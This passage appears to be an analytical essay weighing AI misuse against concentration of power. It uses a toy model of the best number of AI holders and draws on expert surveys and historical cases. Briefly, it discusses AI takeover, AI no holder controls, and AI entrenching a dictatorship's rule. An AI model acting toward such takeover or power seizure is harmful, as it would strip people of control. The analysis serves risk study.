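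## How the two dangers can be compared

If courts and opposition parties had the same models as the people they watch, seizing power would be harder, but a few more people would be able to misuse the models. Because changing how many people have the models affects both risks, either side can be right about the danger it fears and still recommend the wrong policy.

### A simple model of both risks

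The following model is only an illustration. It shows how the two risks combine, not how large they are. Suppose that *n* people or organisations can use a powerful AI without restrictions, and that each has a small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it. As long as *pn* is small, the earlier formula for many holders gives a total misuse risk of about *pn*. Suppose also that a single holder would have a chance *t* of coming to dominate everyone else, and that two holders would halve that chance, ten would cut it to a tenth, and so on. The combined risk is then roughly

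*pn* + *t*/*n*

An extra holder adds *p* to the misuse risk and, once there are more than a few holders, takes about *t*/*n*² off the domination risk. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which is at

*n* = √(*t*/*p*)

If *t* is 20% and *p* is 0.1%, the total risk is lowest with about 14 holders, at about 3%. If *p* is one in a million, the total risk is lowest with about 450 holders, at about 0.1%. The table uses the exact formula for misuse, because *pn* is too high when there are many holders.

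| Holders | Total risk if *p* is 0.1% | Total risk if *p* is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 450 | 36% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

Having twice or half the best number of holders, *n*, raises the total risk by only a quarter, but a large error about *p* can raise it far more. If a government allowed 14 holders because it believed *p* was 0.1%, when it was really one in a million, the total risk would be about 16 times higher than necessary. If it allowed 450 because it believed *p* was one in a million, when it was really 0.1%, the risk would be 36% instead of 3%.

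### How each side would change the model

Supporters of restriction think *p* is high. If it were 1%, the total risk would be lowest with four or five holders, but would still be about 9%. Hendrycks and colleagues use reasoning similar to the model's when they write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make one. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude. If each person posed a one-in-a-million risk, 30,000 people would together pose a 3% risk, and three million would pose a 95% risk.

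Some supporters of restriction also deny that *t* falls as *n* rises. If Amodei is right that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, the risk of domination would hardly change even if a million people downloaded a model. The total would then be about *pn* + *t*, which is lowest with a single holder. Amodei does not draw that conclusion, because he wants rules that constrain the leading companies. Such rules would make restriction safer by lowering *t*. If they cut *t* from 20% to 5%, with *p* at 0.1%, the best number of holders would fall from 14 to 7 and the total risk would halve.

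Supporters of wide access say that defence makes *p* fall as *n* grows. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out an argument of this kind by the AI scientist Yann LeCun. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as an attacker's, which would block attempted manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead.

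This argument removes the conflict between the two risks only if *p* falls at least in proportion to the increase in the number of holders. If ten times as many holders made each one a tenth as dangerous, the misuse risk would stay the same, and adding holders would always reduce the total risk. If *p* started at 0.1% and fell only in proportion to the square root of *n*, the best number of holders would be about 54 and the total risk about 1.1%. The evidence on the offence-defence balance suggests that *p* could fall quickly for software once people repair flaws promptly, but much more slowly for biology.

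Restriction may also fail to keep *n* low. The July letter on open weights, which Willison quotes, points out that attackers can breach closed models. If a government licensed 14 holders, there might still be a 15th who had stolen a model.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all holders alike, but a hundred holders offer little protection against domination if one has 90% of the computing power and the others share the rest equally. By the squared-shares measure that competition authorities use, they are equivalent to only about 1.2 equal holders.

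Holders also differ in how much harm they could do. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. It finds that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. It also finds that weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. For example, suppose that ten states and a million amateurs all try, and that states succeed at each step 90% of the time and amateurs 10% of the time. With six steps, the expected number of successes is about five states and one amateur. With three steps, it is about seven states and a thousand amateurs. An AI that guided people through half the steps would therefore make both groups more dangerous and make an amateur the most likely attacker.

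War between holders is missing too. Two holders form one pair that could fight and 14 form 91, but even one pair can be dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Their agreement would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

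The model's largest omission may be AI that no holder controls. Each new developer could then add to the risk without intending any harm, which would have the same effect as raising *p*. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), better alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover but, other things being equal, raises the expected risk of misuse, because an obedient AI can carry out a malicious owner's plans. Partial alignment might avoid both catastrophes, or it might do little to prevent a takeover while still making misuse easier.

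The two dangers can also combine, because misuse by an outsider can itself be a seizure of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if an army relies on AI, a hacker who breaks into its systems can take control of its weapons as well as disable them.

### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the five years to 2030.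 Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in".

The experts gave one set of answers for a future without new measures against AI risks and another for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
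| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the second and third rows give the clearest comparison between the two sides' fears. Weapons and cyberattacks came out three points higher than centralised power, but the uncertainty ranges (15.1–27.5% and 12.1–24.8%) overlap heavily. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the two most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and centralised power (23.5%). The survey gives little support for dismissing either danger, and it doesn't show that one is larger.

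The percentages also make the comparison look more exact than it is. The centralised power category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen without anyone dominating others. The scale puts authoritarian lock-in level with a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues suggest it might belong closer to 100 million. If so, two risks with similar percentages could differ greatly in seriousness.

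The percentages may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and the respondents each rated only the risks they specialised in. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they counted only much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

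The survey has a more basic limitation as a guide to access policy, because it had no question about how the risks would change if ten times as many people held powerful AI. An expert who put both dangers at 20% could favour either side, depending on which danger they expected to grow faster as access changed. Amodei, for instance, wants some restrictions even though Anthropic, in its statement on open weights, ranks misuse by attackers below misuse by authoritarian governments.

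### Why people disagree

Koçak and colleagues studied the reasoning behind people's views instead of their estimates. They used several language models to analyse episodes of the interview programme *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them. The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic conclusion about existential risk with a pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other.

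The models searched each contradiction for its root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

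The study did not examine the dispute over centralising AI. But if that dispute has a similar structure, the two sides disagree mainly about how large *p* and *t* are and how they change with *n*, and less about what counts as a disaster. Evidence could then bring them closer. However, the pattern varied by subject, and when guests discussed AI companions, a third of the differences concerned values. People who disagree about centralisation may also differ over how much freedom they would give up for more safety.

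The method seems to extract arguments accurately, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But the guests on one podcast don't represent experts or the public. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values. The study can show where two arguments conflict, but not which is right or whether they are the real reasons for the speakers' views.

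### Which disasters can be undone

Even if the two dangers were equally likely, a person might prefer the one that left more chance of recovery. Nobody can call back a virus once it is released, and it can spread faster than governments respond. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. But epidemics eventually end, and survivors can rebuild. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that an argument that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain much more than how the disaster begins, because people live far apart and some might adapt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) likewise suggests that there may be few ways for humanity to go extinct.

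A developer cannot recall a published model either, but the danger from it can shrink as people repair software and stockpile protective equipment.

Dictatorships have so far been reversible. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Soviet regime lasted 74. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, such regimes have fallen through outside enemies, resistance at home, or changes after a leader's death. AI could weaken all three causes. A state with much better AI could defeat its rivals and find dissidents before they organised. A dictator could also arrange for an AI to control the army and police after the dictator's death, with error correction to keep its goals from drifting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power based on AI infrastructure as nearly impossible to reverse once established.

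This possibility weakens the earlier argument that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. That argument holds only while somebody can still make the laboratory release the model. If the holders have used their monopoly to remove everyone who could overrule them, the decision to withhold is no easier to reverse than a release. Reversibility is therefore a reason to prefer restrictions that expire unless an independent body renews them.

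### What people would notice first

An attack with a new virus might come without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which a virus with a long incubation period spreads for months before anyone detects it. Governments can get earlier warning by testing what AI models can do, but such tests do not show who intends to use a model for an attack, or when.

The growth of domination is easier to see, since anyone can follow market shares, chip ownership and restrictions on access. It is harder to interpret because each of these can have an innocent explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that gradual disempowerment need not involve any sudden disaster. A coup, by contrast, could be over quickly. In either case, people might no longer be able to respond by the time the evidence was unmistakable.

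### What history can show

Past death tolls seem to support the case for wide access. According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, perhaps more than 100 million. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Terrorists using biological or chemical weapons have killed far fewer people.

States have also done most of the work on biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that had programmes in the twentieth century. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how the Soviet programme made diseases more virulent and harder to treat, and how Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. Keeping such weapons from private citizens would not have prevented this.

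But the historical record reflects what people were able to do as well as what they wanted to do. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity and weakness of bioterrorism mostly to limited technology, and predicts that many groups would be willing to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If AI gives them the means, a century of small attacks is poor evidence about the next decade. The fear of permanent dictatorship also goes beyond the record, because it depends on AI removing what brought earlier dictatorships down. There is stronger historical evidence that concentrated power can kill millions than that it can last forever.

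### Whether tyranny could be as bad as extinction

Some philosophers think a lasting tyranny could be as bad as human extinction. They start from the idea that extinction would destroy humanity's future as well as kill everyone alive at the time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe, loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. A permanent tyranny could do this even if billions of people survived. Ord calls such an outcome an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

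Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A tyranny in which life was barely worth living might be worth 5, so humanity would lose 95% of the value it could have had. If most lives under a tyranny contained more suffering than good, its value would be below zero, making it worse than extinction.

The argument depends on the tyranny being permanent. A regime that lasted 200 years would be terrible, but people might still have a good future after it fell. Even the definition leaves room for disagreement about what humanity's potential means. A small chance of overthrowing the regime could preserve most of that potential if it means the best future still open to humanity, but preserves very little if it means the expected value of that future.

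A permanent tyranny may also be very unlikely. A rough calculation by 80,000 Hours puts the chance below 1% over about the next century. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both are largely guesswork, and Caplan made his long before today's AI.

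Other critics object to measuring catastrophes by lost value at all. *Democratising Risk* argues that this ties the study of existential risk to one group's values, and recommends studying how disasters happen separately from judging how bad they would be. A person who cares mainly about people now alive, for instance, may think extinction much worse than a tyranny that killed few people, because extinction would kill everyone. Someone who gives equal weight to all possible future generations could think the two nearly as bad as each other.

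Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restricting the most dangerous models, also warn that surveillance and keeping AI in trusted hands could become an "overcorrection" that locks in a totalitarian regime.

The simple model can include these judgements by multiplying *t* by a weight *w*, the number of times worse domination would be than a typical misuse catastrophe. The best number of holders then becomes √(*wt*/*p*). With *t* at 20% and *p* at 0.1%, a weight of 100 raises the best number from 14 to about 141. The risk of domination would fall to 0.14%, but the risk of a misuse catastrophe would rise to about 13%. Most domination would probably be neither permanent nor totalitarian, so the possibility of an endless tyranny is not enough alone to justify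 a weight that high. If the typical misuse catastrophe were a pandemic that could end civilisation, the weight might be below 1, which would put the best number below 14.
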